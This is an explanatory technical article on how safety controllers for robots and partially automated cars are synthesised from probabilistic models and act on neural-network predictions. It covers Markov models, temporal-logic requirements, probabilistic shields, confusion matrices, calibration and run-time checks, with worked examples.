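# Synthesising safety controllers that act on learned predictions, and checking them against models of human behaviour

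## Safety controllers, learned predictions and probabilistic models

A safety controller is the part of an automated system that steps in to keep risk within a stated limit. For example, a car that drives itself only on some roads and in some weather will eventually reach a road outside its design limits, and a person will have to take over. People find it very hard to stay attentive while a machine does the work, so such a car can carry sensors that track the driver's eyes and heart rate and a neural network that estimates from these signals whether the driver could take over. A safety controller then decides which alerts, if any, to issue from a light, a sound and a vibration.

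The network is a learned predictor whose behaviour comes from training data, and some of its estimates are wrong. The controller is conventional software with a limited set of decisions. Engineers can generate it automatically from a model of the system and a formal statement of requirements, which is called controller synthesis. The University of York's project page *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a prototype alert system of this kind that researchers at York, the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University developed together.

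What a driver must do depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International's J3016 standard ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the driver must supervise the system all the time. At Level 3, the driver need not supervise, but must remain "receptive" to a takeover request, which is a demand to resume manual control, and must respond to it properly. A Level 4 car may also issue a takeover request, but if nobody responds, it performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely.

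*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) draws on the 2018 edition of that standard and on the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. As adopted in June 2020, the regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. These systems must ask the driver to take over when the car approaches a road outside the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), or when the driver is inattentive and ignores the alerts. If the driver does not respond to the request, the system stops the car, possibly in a motorway lane. Because stopping is a last resort, there is good reason to regain the driver's attention well before then.

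### Three separate questions

A safe handover depends on three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The network's prediction may be wrong. For example, it may classify a driver as attentive when the driver is reading a message. To measure how often this happens, researchers compare the network's predictions with the driver's state in cases where they know it, and count the errors of each type in a table called a confusion matrix.

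A safety controller can choose the wrong action even when the prediction is right. For example, it can receive a correct prediction that the driver is inattentive and turn on a small dashboard light, which a driver looking at a phone will not see. This is a fault in the decision rule, and designers can look for it by analysing a model before anyone drives the car.

Only data about people can show whether the person responds as assumed. An alarm that draws drivers' attention back to the road in a simulator may irritate them after an hour of real traffic, or they may learn to ignore it. Further work on the network or the decision rule would not reveal this.

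A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a bad answer to another. An accurate network is of little use if the controller issues the wrong alert, and even the best alert has no effect on a driver who has started ignoring alerts.

### The robot and the driver

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) applies a synthesis method called DeepDECS to two cases that together raise all three questions.

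In one, a mobile robot travels between two locations through a series of waypoints, to inspect infrastructure or carry goods in a warehouse. Another moving agent may cross its path. At each waypoint, a neural network receives that agent's speed, heading, turning rate and position relative to the robot, and predicts whether the robot is on a collision course. The controller then lets the robot proceed or makes it wait and check again. Collisions in this setting cause damage and delay but no catastrophe, so the designers want few of them, along with a short journey. The other agent moves at random and does not react to the robot, so this case does not involve human response.

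In the driver case, sensors record eye movement, heart rate and skin conductance, along with data from the car such as speed and steering angle. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can switch on an optical, an acoustic and a haptic alert in any combination, which gives eight options including no alert. More alerts should restore the driver's attention sooner, but they are also a nuisance. The study describes a Level 3 car whose driver must keep situational awareness at all times, which is stricter than J3016's requirement that the driver be "receptive". A controller that enforces the stricter requirement has more occasions to disturb the driver.

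### Markov chains, with and without unknowns

To analyse a controller before it runs, designers need a model of its environment. The simplest model used here is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, and at each step it moves from the current state to another with fixed probabilities.

The robot at a single waypoint makes a small example. Suppose that each time it looks, it finds itself on a collision course with probability 0.25, the figure in the DeepDECS robot model. If the way is clear, it leaves and completes its journey. If the way is blocked, it waits with probability 0.8 and looks again, and otherwise sets off and collides. Write p for the probability that the robot finishes without a collision. Either the way is clear at once (0.75), or it is blocked, the robot waits, and it is back where it started (0.25 × 0.8), so

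p = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 × p.

The solution is p = 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.9375. The example treats each look as independent of the previous ones. In a real corridor, an agent that blocks the way now will probably still block it a second later, and modelling this requires more states.

The 0.8 was an arbitrary choice of controller. In a parametric Markov chain the designer leaves such a number open. With x for the probability of waiting when the way is blocked, the same equation gives

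p = 0.75 / (1 − 0.25x),

a formula that covers every controller of this type at once. A requirement that p be at least 0.9 becomes a condition on x, namely x ≥ 2/3. Synthesis, in this tiny case, is a line of algebra.

Larger chains are harder because one parameter can occur in several places and have opposite effects there. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, show this with a well-known procedure that imitates a six-sided die by repeated coin tosses. In their version there are two coins, which land heads with unknown probabilities x and y, and one face of the die comes up with probability

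x(1 − y)(1 − x) / (1 − xy).

For fair coins this is 1/6, as it should be. For x = 0.4 and y = 0.7 it is 1/10. The factor x(1 − x) creates a conflict, since a larger x makes one of the necessary tosses more likely and another less likely. With many parameters of this sort, finding values that meet a requirement is computationally hard, and practical tools often use approximate or heuristic search.

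Probabilities alone say nothing about time or annoyance. For these the modeller attaches a number to states or transitions, and the model accumulates it along the way. The literature calls such a number a reward, even where it stands for a cost. Let each wait of the robot cost five seconds. The expected waiting time E then satisfies E = 0.25x(5 + E), which gives E = 1.25x / (1 − 0.25x). The two formulas together show what a more cautious robot gains and pays:

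| Probability of waiting when blocked (x) | Probability of finishing without collision | Expected waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 s |
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.71 s |
| 2/3 | 0.90 | 1.00 s |
| 0.8 | 0.9375 | 1.25 s |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 s |

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process represents the decision as a choice of action instead of an unknown number. Each state has a set of available actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six locations. In one location, the robot can try to go east or southeast. If it tries east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4, so it needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, attempts on average.

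A strategy, or policy, is a rule that selects an action in every situation. Fixing the strategy removes all choices, so the process behaves as a Markov chain. The same model can be used for verification, which checks whether a requirement holds under every strategy, and for synthesis, which searches for one strategy under which it holds. Suppose the robot blocked at the waypoint can choose between "wait" and "go", and must finish safely with probability at least 0.9. Verification fails because a robot that always goes finishes safely with probability only 0.75. Synthesis succeeds because a robot that always waits finishes safely with probability 1.

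A strategy in an ordinary Markov decision process can depend on the true state, but the robot's controller has to rely on the network's prediction, which may be wrong. Models in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state are called partially observable, and they are considerably harder to solve. Jansen and colleagues explain that searching for a controller with limited memory in such a model is equivalent to searching for parameter values in a parametric Markov chain. DeepDECS uses the parametric approach because the available tools for partially observable models could not handle its combination of limits and competing objectives.

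### What a probabilistic model checker computes

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes a Markov model and a requirement and calculates the relevant probability or expected cost. PRISM and Storm are widely used examples. For a Markov chain, the program mainly solves equations of the kind solved above, with one unknown per state. For a Markov decision process, it also has to find the best or worst action in every state, usually by value iteration, which starts from a crude guess and improves it step by step. For the robot that always waits when blocked, the successive values are 0.75, 0.9375, 0.984 and 0.996, the probabilities of having left safely after one, two, three and four looks. These values approach 1 without reaching it, so the program has to stop at an approximation. Some variants of the method give a proven bound on the remaining error.

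The calculation covers every course of events that the model allows, including very rare ones, whereas running a simulation many times and counting collisions covers only a sample of them. The models can become very large, because every relevant combination of circumstances needs its own state and the combinations multiply. Tools can still analyse some very large models if the structure is regular. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on models with more than ten billion states.

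### Requirements in temporal logic

A model checker needs its requirement in a formal notation. Temporal logic is a family of notations for statements about the order of events, and probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities and, in an extended form, expected costs. The robot's main requirement in words is: no collision until the journey is done, with probability at least 0.9. In PCTL this becomes

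P≥0.9 [ ¬collision U done ].

The sign ¬ means "not", U means "until", and *collision* and *done* are labels that the modeller attaches to states. "Until" is stricter here than in everyday speech because the event after it must eventually happen. A robot therefore can't satisfy the formula by staying at its waypoint forever, since it would never collide but would also never be done.

For the driver one requirement is that the expected risk over 45 minutes be at most 100:

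R^risk≤100 [ C≤45 min ].

Here R stands for the expected value of an accumulated quantity and C for accumulation up to a time limit. The model runs in steps, not minutes, so the DeepDECS study gives the limit as the number of steps in a 45-minute drive.

The robot's requirement limits the share of journeys that go wrong, while the driver's limits the average risk accumulated per journey. The driver's requirement can therefore hold even if a few journeys are very risky. If 99 journeys accumulate a risk of 60 each and one accumulates 3,000, the mean is 89.4, which is below the limit of 100. The risk is a sum of scores that the modellers assigned to situations in the model, not a probability of a crash, so the limit is only as meaningful as those scores.

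Both cases add objectives to these limits. The robot should maximise its chance of a collision-free journey and minimise its travel time. The driver's controller must keep expected nuisance below 6,000 on a similar scale, and within the two limits it should make both risk and nuisance as small as possible. No controller is best on every objective, so the aim of synthesis is to find Pareto-optimal controllers, meaning that no other controller does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In the table above, every row is Pareto-optimal for collisions and waiting time, although only the last three meet the limit of 0.9. A robot that always waits when blocked, and also waits half the time when the way is clear, is not Pareto-optimal. It too finishes safely with probability 1, but its expected waiting time is 8.3 seconds instead of 1.67. The Pareto-optimal controllers together form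 the Pareto front. People must choose which of them to install by deciding how much delay or annoyance a given reduction in risk is worth.

### What "correct by construction" means

In its first decades, probabilistic model checking served mostly to examine existing designs, such as network protocols. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe in their 2025 survey that the trend in robotics and autonomous systems is now to generate controllers that are "correct by construction". This means that the procedure that produces the controller also establishes that it meets the formal requirements.

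The procedure only establishes a fact about the model. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says the technique's guarantees cover all possible events in the system, which is true if "the system" means the Markov decision process on which the tool ran. The guarantees do not cover events left out of the model or cases where its probabilities are wrong. For example, the robot that waits with probability 2/3 when blocked exactly meets its requirement of finishing safely with probability 0.90 if the way is blocked 25 per cent of the time. In a busier warehouse, where the way is blocked 40 per cent of the time, the same controller finishes safely with probability 0.82, even though the original calculation was correct.

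The network's errors have a similar effect. Suppose it misses one blocked path in ten, independently at each look, and never raises a false alarm. A controller designed to wait whenever the path is blocked will then do so only nine times in ten, and its probability of finishing safely falls from 1 to 0.968. A designer who knows the error rate can include it in the model. But that rate comes from test data, and Calinescu and colleagues state in the DeepDECS study that their guarantees hold only for the operating conditions that the test data represent. Their example of a mismatch is an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in snow.

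In their 2021 design for the driver case, Calinescu and colleagues needed rates for how quickly the controller acts and how quickly drivers move between levels of attention under each combination of alerts and speed. An engineer can obtain the controller's rate by analysing its code; a controller that takes half a second to act has a rate of two per second. The drivers' rates, which the designers describe as much more difficult to determine, have to come from published studies, experiments or recordings of people on the road.

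## Synthesising a safety controller when its inputs are assumed correct

Synthesis is easiest to follow when the controller receives the true state of the system. The robot's controller then has correct information about whether the path is blocked, and the car's controller about whether the driver is attentive. The remaining problem is to choose among the interventions available to the controller.

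Some safety controllers, called shields, block individual actions. For example, if a robot's planner selects driving on while another agent is in the way, the shield blocks that action. Other safety controllers hand the whole system over to a simpler controller that engineers trust, which is called the Simplex architecture. In factories, a safety controller often moves a machine into a safer mode, such as slow motion, in which it can keep working. The controller in the driver case can only alert a person and relies on that person to respond.

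### Switching to a trusted controller

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the three parts of a Simplex system. A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation, and may be complex, adaptive and unverified. A high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe, but may perform less well. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches between the two controllers. An unverified neural network can therefore steer a robot safely, provided that the module switches to the high-assurance controller early enough.

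"Early enough" means while the state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the trusted controller can start from it and keep the system within its safety limits from then on. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s, and the trusted controller brakes at 2 m/s². The robot needs one metre to stop, so it must start braking at least one metre from the wall. If the decision module checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the module should switch at 1.2 metres. Designers commonly derive the switching rule this way, shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step.

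A wider margin makes the system more cautious, because the trusted controller takes over in situations that the other controller would have handled. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the architecture succeeds only if the switching rule is safe and still allows good performance, and designers can't write such a rule without a good description of the recoverable region.

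The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll and pull to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground. This works because up is usually the obvious safe direction for an aircraft close to the ground.

### Calculating a shield

A shield leaves the main controller in charge but blocks some of its possible actions. The classical version blocks every action that has any chance of leading to harm. In an uncertain environment, this may leave the controller very few actions, and sometimes none. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore proposed shields that tolerate a small risk. Using a Markov decision process, a model checker calculates, for each action in each state, the probability of reaching a harmful state if the system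 takes that action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the actions for which this probability is too high.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example model with three states, which is small enough to work through by hand. We can think of the model as a robot that has to pass crossing A, then crossing B, then a narrow exit. At each crossing the robot can wait until the way is clear, which carries no risk, or drive straight on, which causes a collision with probability 0.1. At the exit it has no choice, and collides with probability 0.1.

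The calculation runs backwards from the exit. A robot that waits at B still has to pass the exit, so it later collides with probability 0.1. If it drives on at B, it collides there with probability 0.1 or reaches the exit with probability 0.9, so its total probability of collision is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The probabilities for waiting and driving on at A are the same, because the safest choice after A is to wait at B.

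| Place | Action | Least achievable probability of a later collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | wait | 0.10 |
| A | drive on | 0.19 |
| B | wait | 0.10 |
| B | drive on | 0.19 |
| Exit | drive on | 0.10 |

In operation, the shield only has to look up the row for the current state, which will be the wrong row if perception is mistaken. With a threshold of 0.15, it makes the robot wait at both crossings, while a threshold of 0.05 blocks every action in the table and leaves the robot stuck.

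To avoid such dead ends, Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available in the same state. If v is the number for an action and v* the number for the safest action, the shield allows the action when

δ × v ≤ v*,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. In the example, the robot may drive on at a crossing as long as δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. At least one action is always available. A later design, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a fixed threshold where it can, and where no action meets the threshold it allows only those close to the safest. The relative rule has a drawback of its own: if the safest action carries no risk at all, v* is zero, and any δ above zero blocks every action with even the slightest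 risk.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a program that learned to play by trial and error. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation and calculated the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. Because safety does not depend on which dots the player has eaten, their model of a typical maze needed about 10¹² states instead of 10⁵⁰. In a small maze with one ghost, the program won 84 per cent of its training games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its scores. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a second experiment, with forklifts in a warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

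### Thresholds for single actions and limits for the whole journey

Suppose the probability of a collision on the robot's whole journey must be at most 0.2. Every number in the table is below 0.2, so a shield with that threshold blocks nothing. Yet a robot that drives on at both crossings collides with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The numbers in the table are for a robot that acts as safely as possible after the current action, whereas this one drives on again at the second crossing. A threshold below 0.19 would reduce the probability of a collision to 0.1, but it would also block driving on at one crossing and waiting at the other, which has a collision probability of 0.19 and meets the requirement.

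Heck and colleagues found both kinds of failure in their experiments. In a model of power management, an agent that pursued its goal without regard to safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479, yet a threshold shield allowed all its actions, even when the limit was 0.01. In a corridor with a slippery floor and a pit, the classical shield was too strict. It allowed only 2 per cent of a similar agent's actions even when the limit was 0.2, although that agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125 and would have met the limit without a shield.

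One remedy is to keep a running total of the risk taken. In the robot example, 0.1 of the permitted risk of 0.2 is unavoidable, which leaves a budget of 0.1. Driving on at A uses 0.09 of it. The robot reaches B with probability 0.9, so driving on there as well would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the budget. The robot may therefore drive on at one crossing but not at both. Heck and colleagues call this an optimistic shield, because the calculation assumes that the robot would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not arise.

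When the route depends on chance, that assumption can be wrong. Suppose a robot ends up in the left or the right corridor with equal probability, and in either one it can drive carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must be at most 0.5. A robot that is reckless in only one corridor meets this limit, but one that is reckless in both always crashes. On any one journey, the shield has information about only one corridor. If it allows reckless driving in both, it fails to enforce the limit, and if it forbids it in one, it interferes with a robot that is reckless only there and so meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a robot that already meets it.

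Some over-caution is therefore unavoidable in such models, but the amount varies widely. Heck and colleagues also build shields step by step from recorded behaviour, adding a permission only if the worst behaviour the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the slippery corridor, with a limit of 0.1, one such shield allowed about 20 per cent of the agent's actions, ten times as many as the classical shield, and kept the probability of falling into the pit to 0.1.

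### From a table of hazards to a controller

A machine that works next to people needs responses between "allowed" and "blocked". The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 recommends four safety modes for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. The robot can stop but keep its power on, move only when a person guides it by hand, adapt its speed to its distance from the nearest person, or work with limited power and force.

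*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) presents a method for generating a controller that chooses among such modes. It applies the method to a work cell at a British company, where an operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces across a bench and the arm takes them to a spot welder. A range finder and a light barrier already triggered an emergency stop when somebody came too close. The new controller was meant to handle several hazards in different ways and, where possible, let work resume afterwards.

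The engineers first describe the work process as a set of rules, each with a condition and an effect. For example, the arm may pick up a workpiece if both are at the bench, the gripper is empty and the current safety mode permits the movement.

The engineers then list what can go wrong. The table for this cell contains three accidents, such as a harsh collision between arm and operator, and four causes that leave time to react. One such cause is the operator being close to the welding spot while the welder is active and the robot is working. At any time, the method treats each of these seven hazards as inactive, active, mitigated or having led to a mishap. The engineers also supply probabilities. In this model, the range finder fails to detect the operator in 5 per cent of cases, and the operator enters the cell while knowing that the machines are running in 10 per cent. A hazard that the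 controller misses or handles too late leads to a mishap in 20 per cent of cases.

For each cause, the engineers write down one or more mitigations and the conditions for resuming work. A mitigation may combine a change of mode with an alert. For example, if the operator is too close to the welding spot, the controller can switch off the welder, stop the arm and tell the operator to leave. Each mitigation has scores for the disruption, nuisance and effort it causes, which in this example are 10, 2 and 1.

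A tool called YAP translates these descriptions into a Markov decision process. Engineers rank the modes and activities by risk, and YAP uses this ranking to ensure that a mitigation never moves the cell into a riskier mode. YAP leaves the choice open where several responses are possible. The model checker PRISM then searches for a policy that best meets the stated objectives, such as the highest productivity within a limit on risk. PRISM can then check other properties of this policy, such as whether the cell can still finish its production cycle after a hazard.

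The policy specifies what happens in every state, including what the operator and the machines do. The safety controller consists of the policy's entries for the controller's actions. In one sequence from the case study, the operator walks up to the welder and the range finder detects the operator. After the next work step, the controller stops the machines. The operator then leaves, and the controller lets the cell finish its cycle.

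### What the accident figures mean

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model and added one entry of the hazard table each time. The number of states rose from 322 to 21,670, and PRISM needed less than a minute for each policy. As a measure of safety they used conditional accident freedom, which is the probability that the cell returns to a safe state without a mishap once it is in an unsafe one. The results for the full model depended heavily on the objectives, as these values across all unsafe states show:

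| Objectives of the policy | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the controller's potential to reduce risk; finish the tasks | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Productivity; finish the tasks | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Effectiveness of the controller; nuisance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because PRISM chooses the actions of the operator, the arm and the welder as well as those of the controller. There, only the controller's actions earn rewards, so the policy lets the controller act before anything else can happen. Gleirscher and Calinescu justify this by noting that such a controller is usually much faster than a person. In the other two rows, the work also earns rewards, and the policy may continue the work while a hazard is active.

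They acknowledge that high conditional accident freedom does not show that the controller is highly effective, since favourable choices by the operator and the machines may account for part of the result. To separate these contributions, they suggest game-theoretic methods, which can treat the person as an opponent.

The measure also starts from states in which the controller has already detected a critical event, so it excludes the cases that the range finder misses. With the model's figures, these cases lead to a mishap in 0.05 × 0.2, or one in a hundred, of the operator's approaches to the active welder. The measure does not count how often the cell becomes unsafe either. The probabilities were "best guesses", because Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from an industrial application. The case study shows that the method can quickly generate a controller for several hazards,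 but it provides little evidence about how many accidents this controller would prevent in the real cell.

### From the policy to running code

Engineers can introduce programming errors when they turn a policy into software. In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) extended the work on the same cell by translating the controller into executable code and running it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation that can exchange data with the physical system. They used the twin instead of the laboratory copy of the cell partly because of Covid-19 restrictions. For part of the synthesis, they switched to EvoChecker, a tool that uses a genetic algorithm and can handle more complicated combinations of limits and objectives than PRISM alone.

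For the tests, Gleirscher and colleagues converted the properties that the model checker had verified into requirements on timed sequences of events. They then generated random variations of a normal course of work, for example with an operator who waits a little longer before a step, and checked whether the running code met the requirements each time. They report high levels of freedom from accidents and a more useful process, in which work resumed automatically after certain hazards. These tests can reveal differences between the code and the model, but not whether a real operator would obey the instruction to leave.

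*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a method for deriving a set of tests that establishes the full correctness of the controller's code, under certain assumptions about the implementation. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) applied the synthesis method to a mobile robot rather than a fixed arm. They used probabilistic model checking to generate the controller for the robot, which worked alongside an operator in a prototype manufacturing cell.

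### When stopping is the wrong answer

If the requirement mentions only collisions, synthesis can return a controller that always stops the robot. This controller prevents every collision that the robot could cause, but it is useless. The robot's "until" requirement rules it out because the robot must also complete its journey. Tasks of this form are common, and Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) call them reach-avoid tasks in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

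Caution has drawbacks even when it is less extreme. Gleirscher and colleagues list frequent conservative shutdowns and simplistic emergency stops among the reasons why people and robots still do not work together effectively. They also observe that manufacturers accept inferior processes because of safety concerns. The model includes these drawbacks as scores for disruption and nuisance.

The motorway is a harder case because stopping there is itself dangerous. Suppose a driver is no longer paying attention and the car can either stop in its lane at once or issue another alert first. The numbers that follow are invented. The extra seconds of driving during the alert carry a crash risk of 0.001. If the alert fails, the car stops anyway.

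In many models, a stopped car would count as safe, so stopping at once would carry zero risk. Because the alert carries some risk, a shield with the relative rule would block it for any δ above zero. The car would then stop in traffic whenever the driver looked away for too long.

Now let a car that stops in a motorway lane be hit from behind with probability 0.02. If the alert succeeds nine times in ten, the risk of alerting first is

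0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.003,

and stopping at once is nearly seven times as dangerous. The comparison also depends on the driver. If the alert succeeds in fewer than about 5 per cent of cases, an immediate stop is safer after all. The same controller can thus be sensible or reckless depending on two numbers that have nothing to do with its code: the risk to a stationary car and the share of drivers who respond.

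Calling the fallback "safe" is therefore meaningful only if the model also covers what happens after the fallback begins. The model has to include the harm that can come to a stopped car and the return to normal operation, which has its own risks. In Gleirscher and Calinescu's risk model, for example, an erroneous movement of the robot can reactivate a hazard after the controller has mitigated it.

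The result also depends on the period that the calculation covers. Jansen and colleagues had good reasons to limit theirs to ten steps, since the probability of harm over an unlimited period is often one, and a learned model's errors accumulate the further ahead it predicts. But if the calculation for the car ends a few seconds after the car stops, stopping will look safe even in a model that includes rear-end collisions, because most of the traffic that could hit the car will not have arrived yet.

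## Measuring how far a learned prediction can be trusted

When a safety controller acts on a network's predictions instead of the true state, its designers have to count the network's errors. They do this on test data, which are labelled inputs held out from training.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell contains the number of test inputs with that combination. For the robot's collision network, the counts that Calinescu and colleagues give for 49,000 simulated inputs add up as follows, where "clear" means that the robot is not on a collision course:

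| True situation | Predicted: collision course | Predicted: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 5,088 | 533 | 5,621 |
| Clear | 9,713 | 33,666 | 43,379 |

The network is right for 79 per cent of these inputs, whereas a program that always predicted "clear" would be right for 89 per cent but miss every collision course. Accuracy is a poor guide here because it gives a missed collision course and a needless wait the same weight.

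*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses the confusion matrix to build a Markov chain that covers both perception and control. Designers can also use the matrix to calculate recall and precision, the usual measures of a classifier. Recall is the share of collision courses that the network detects, here 91 per cent. Precision is the share of its collision warnings that are correct, here only 34 per cent.

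The controller's Markov model first determines at random whether an agent is in the way, and then what the network predicts. The second step requires the probability of each predicted class given the true class, which is each cell of the confusion matrix divided by its row total. When an agent is in the way, the network detects it with probability 0.905 and misses it with probability 0.095. When the way is clear, it raises a false alarm with probability 0.224.

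Precision would not work here because it depends on how common collision courses are. They make up 11 per cent of the test inputs, but their probability in the robot's Markov model is 25 per cent. At that rate, the same network would have a precision of 57 per cent.

The row probabilities depend on which situations the test data contain within each class, but not on the mix of classes. The published account of the robot data is unclear about what the test set contains. It describes the set as a fifth of 20,000 datapoints, half of them collisions, which would give 4,000 balanced inputs instead of 49,000 unbalanced ones. If error rates vary with the surroundings, designers can estimate them separately for each environment condition, as *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does.

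### The network's own confidence

The confusion matrix gives one set of error rates for all inputs of a class. The network also produces a confidence score for each individual input. Its last layer computes a number z for every class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

For two classes with logits 3 and 0, the softmax values are 0.953 and 0.047. The network predicts the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence. The softmax formula does not ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95 per cent of the time, even though the confidence looks like a probability.

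If they are, the network is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

To measure calibration, researchers group test predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group has an average confidence of 90 per cent but only 75 per cent of its predictions are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

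Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on images from 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. One likely reason is that a large network can learn to classify almost all its training examples correctly, and further training can then improve its training score by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the predicted probabilities got worse.

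Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's miscalibrated confidence by dividing all the logits by one positive constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.818. Developers choose T using labelled data held back from training. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant with a separate temperature for each class.

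Dividing all the logits by a single temperature T doesn't change which is largest, so the network's accuracy stays the same. In a network with two classes, it doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence either. For example, with T = 2, a threshold of 0.8 after scaling selects the same inputs as a threshold of about 0.94 before scaling. Calibration lets designers read a confidence of 0.8 as roughly an 80% chance that the prediction is right, but it doesn't make the score better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

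Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back data come from the same distribution as the data used to evaluate the network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the distribution changed.

### Two run-time checks

A run-time check takes a single prediction and returns "pass" or "fail". In DeepDECS, the controller receives this result together with the predicted class, so it can respond differently to a "clear" that passed and a "clear" that failed. Calinescu and colleagues use two such checks.

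The confidence check passes a prediction if its calibrated confidence is at least 0.8.

The robustness check passes a prediction if changing the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.05 cannot change the predicted class. The designers rescaled positions and angles to run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, a change of 0.05 in a single input is about nine degrees in the other agent's heading, or half a unit of sideways distance, which equals the robot's radius in the simulator.

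Because no program could try every input within this distance, the check uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A framework called GloRo Net calculates the constant and adds the check to the network as an extra layer. Suppose the margin between the two logits can change by at most 20 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.05 it can then change by at most 1, so a prediction with a margin of 3 passes. A prediction with a margin of 0.8 fails, although it might be stable, because the constant has to allow for the inputs where the output changes fastest, and the output may change more slowly near this one.

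For a network with two classes, both checks compare the same margin with a fixed number, although Calinescu and colleagues chose them because they test different properties. With T = 2, the confidence check requires a margin of at least 2 × ln 4, or 2.77, while the robustness check in the example requires more than 1. Every prediction that passes the confidence check would therefore pass the robustness check too. This would explain why one of the four possible combinations of results never occurred in the robot's test data, as reported in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022). In this case, the two checks together grade predictions on one scale with three levels. This is useful, but passing a second check adds less evidence than it would if the checks were independent.

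Both checks are fast enough to run during operation. On a standard laptop, the confidence check took 0.2 milliseconds, and the two together took up to 110 milliseconds per prediction. The United Nations regulation that inspired the driver case allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

### Why a passed check is not proof

Both checks examine only the network's calculation, not the true state of the world. Suppose the training data contained few agents that turn sharply, and the network wrongly classifies a range of such cases as clear. For an input in the middle of that range, the confidence can be high and all similar inputs can receive the same wrong answer. The prediction then passes both checks. To catch the error, the system would need other information, such as a second sensor's reading or a test of whether the input resembles the training data.

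A correct prediction can also fail the robustness check. If an agent is going to pass very close to the robot, a slight change in its position can turn a near miss into a collision. The right answer then changes within the radius, so even a perfect network would fail the check.

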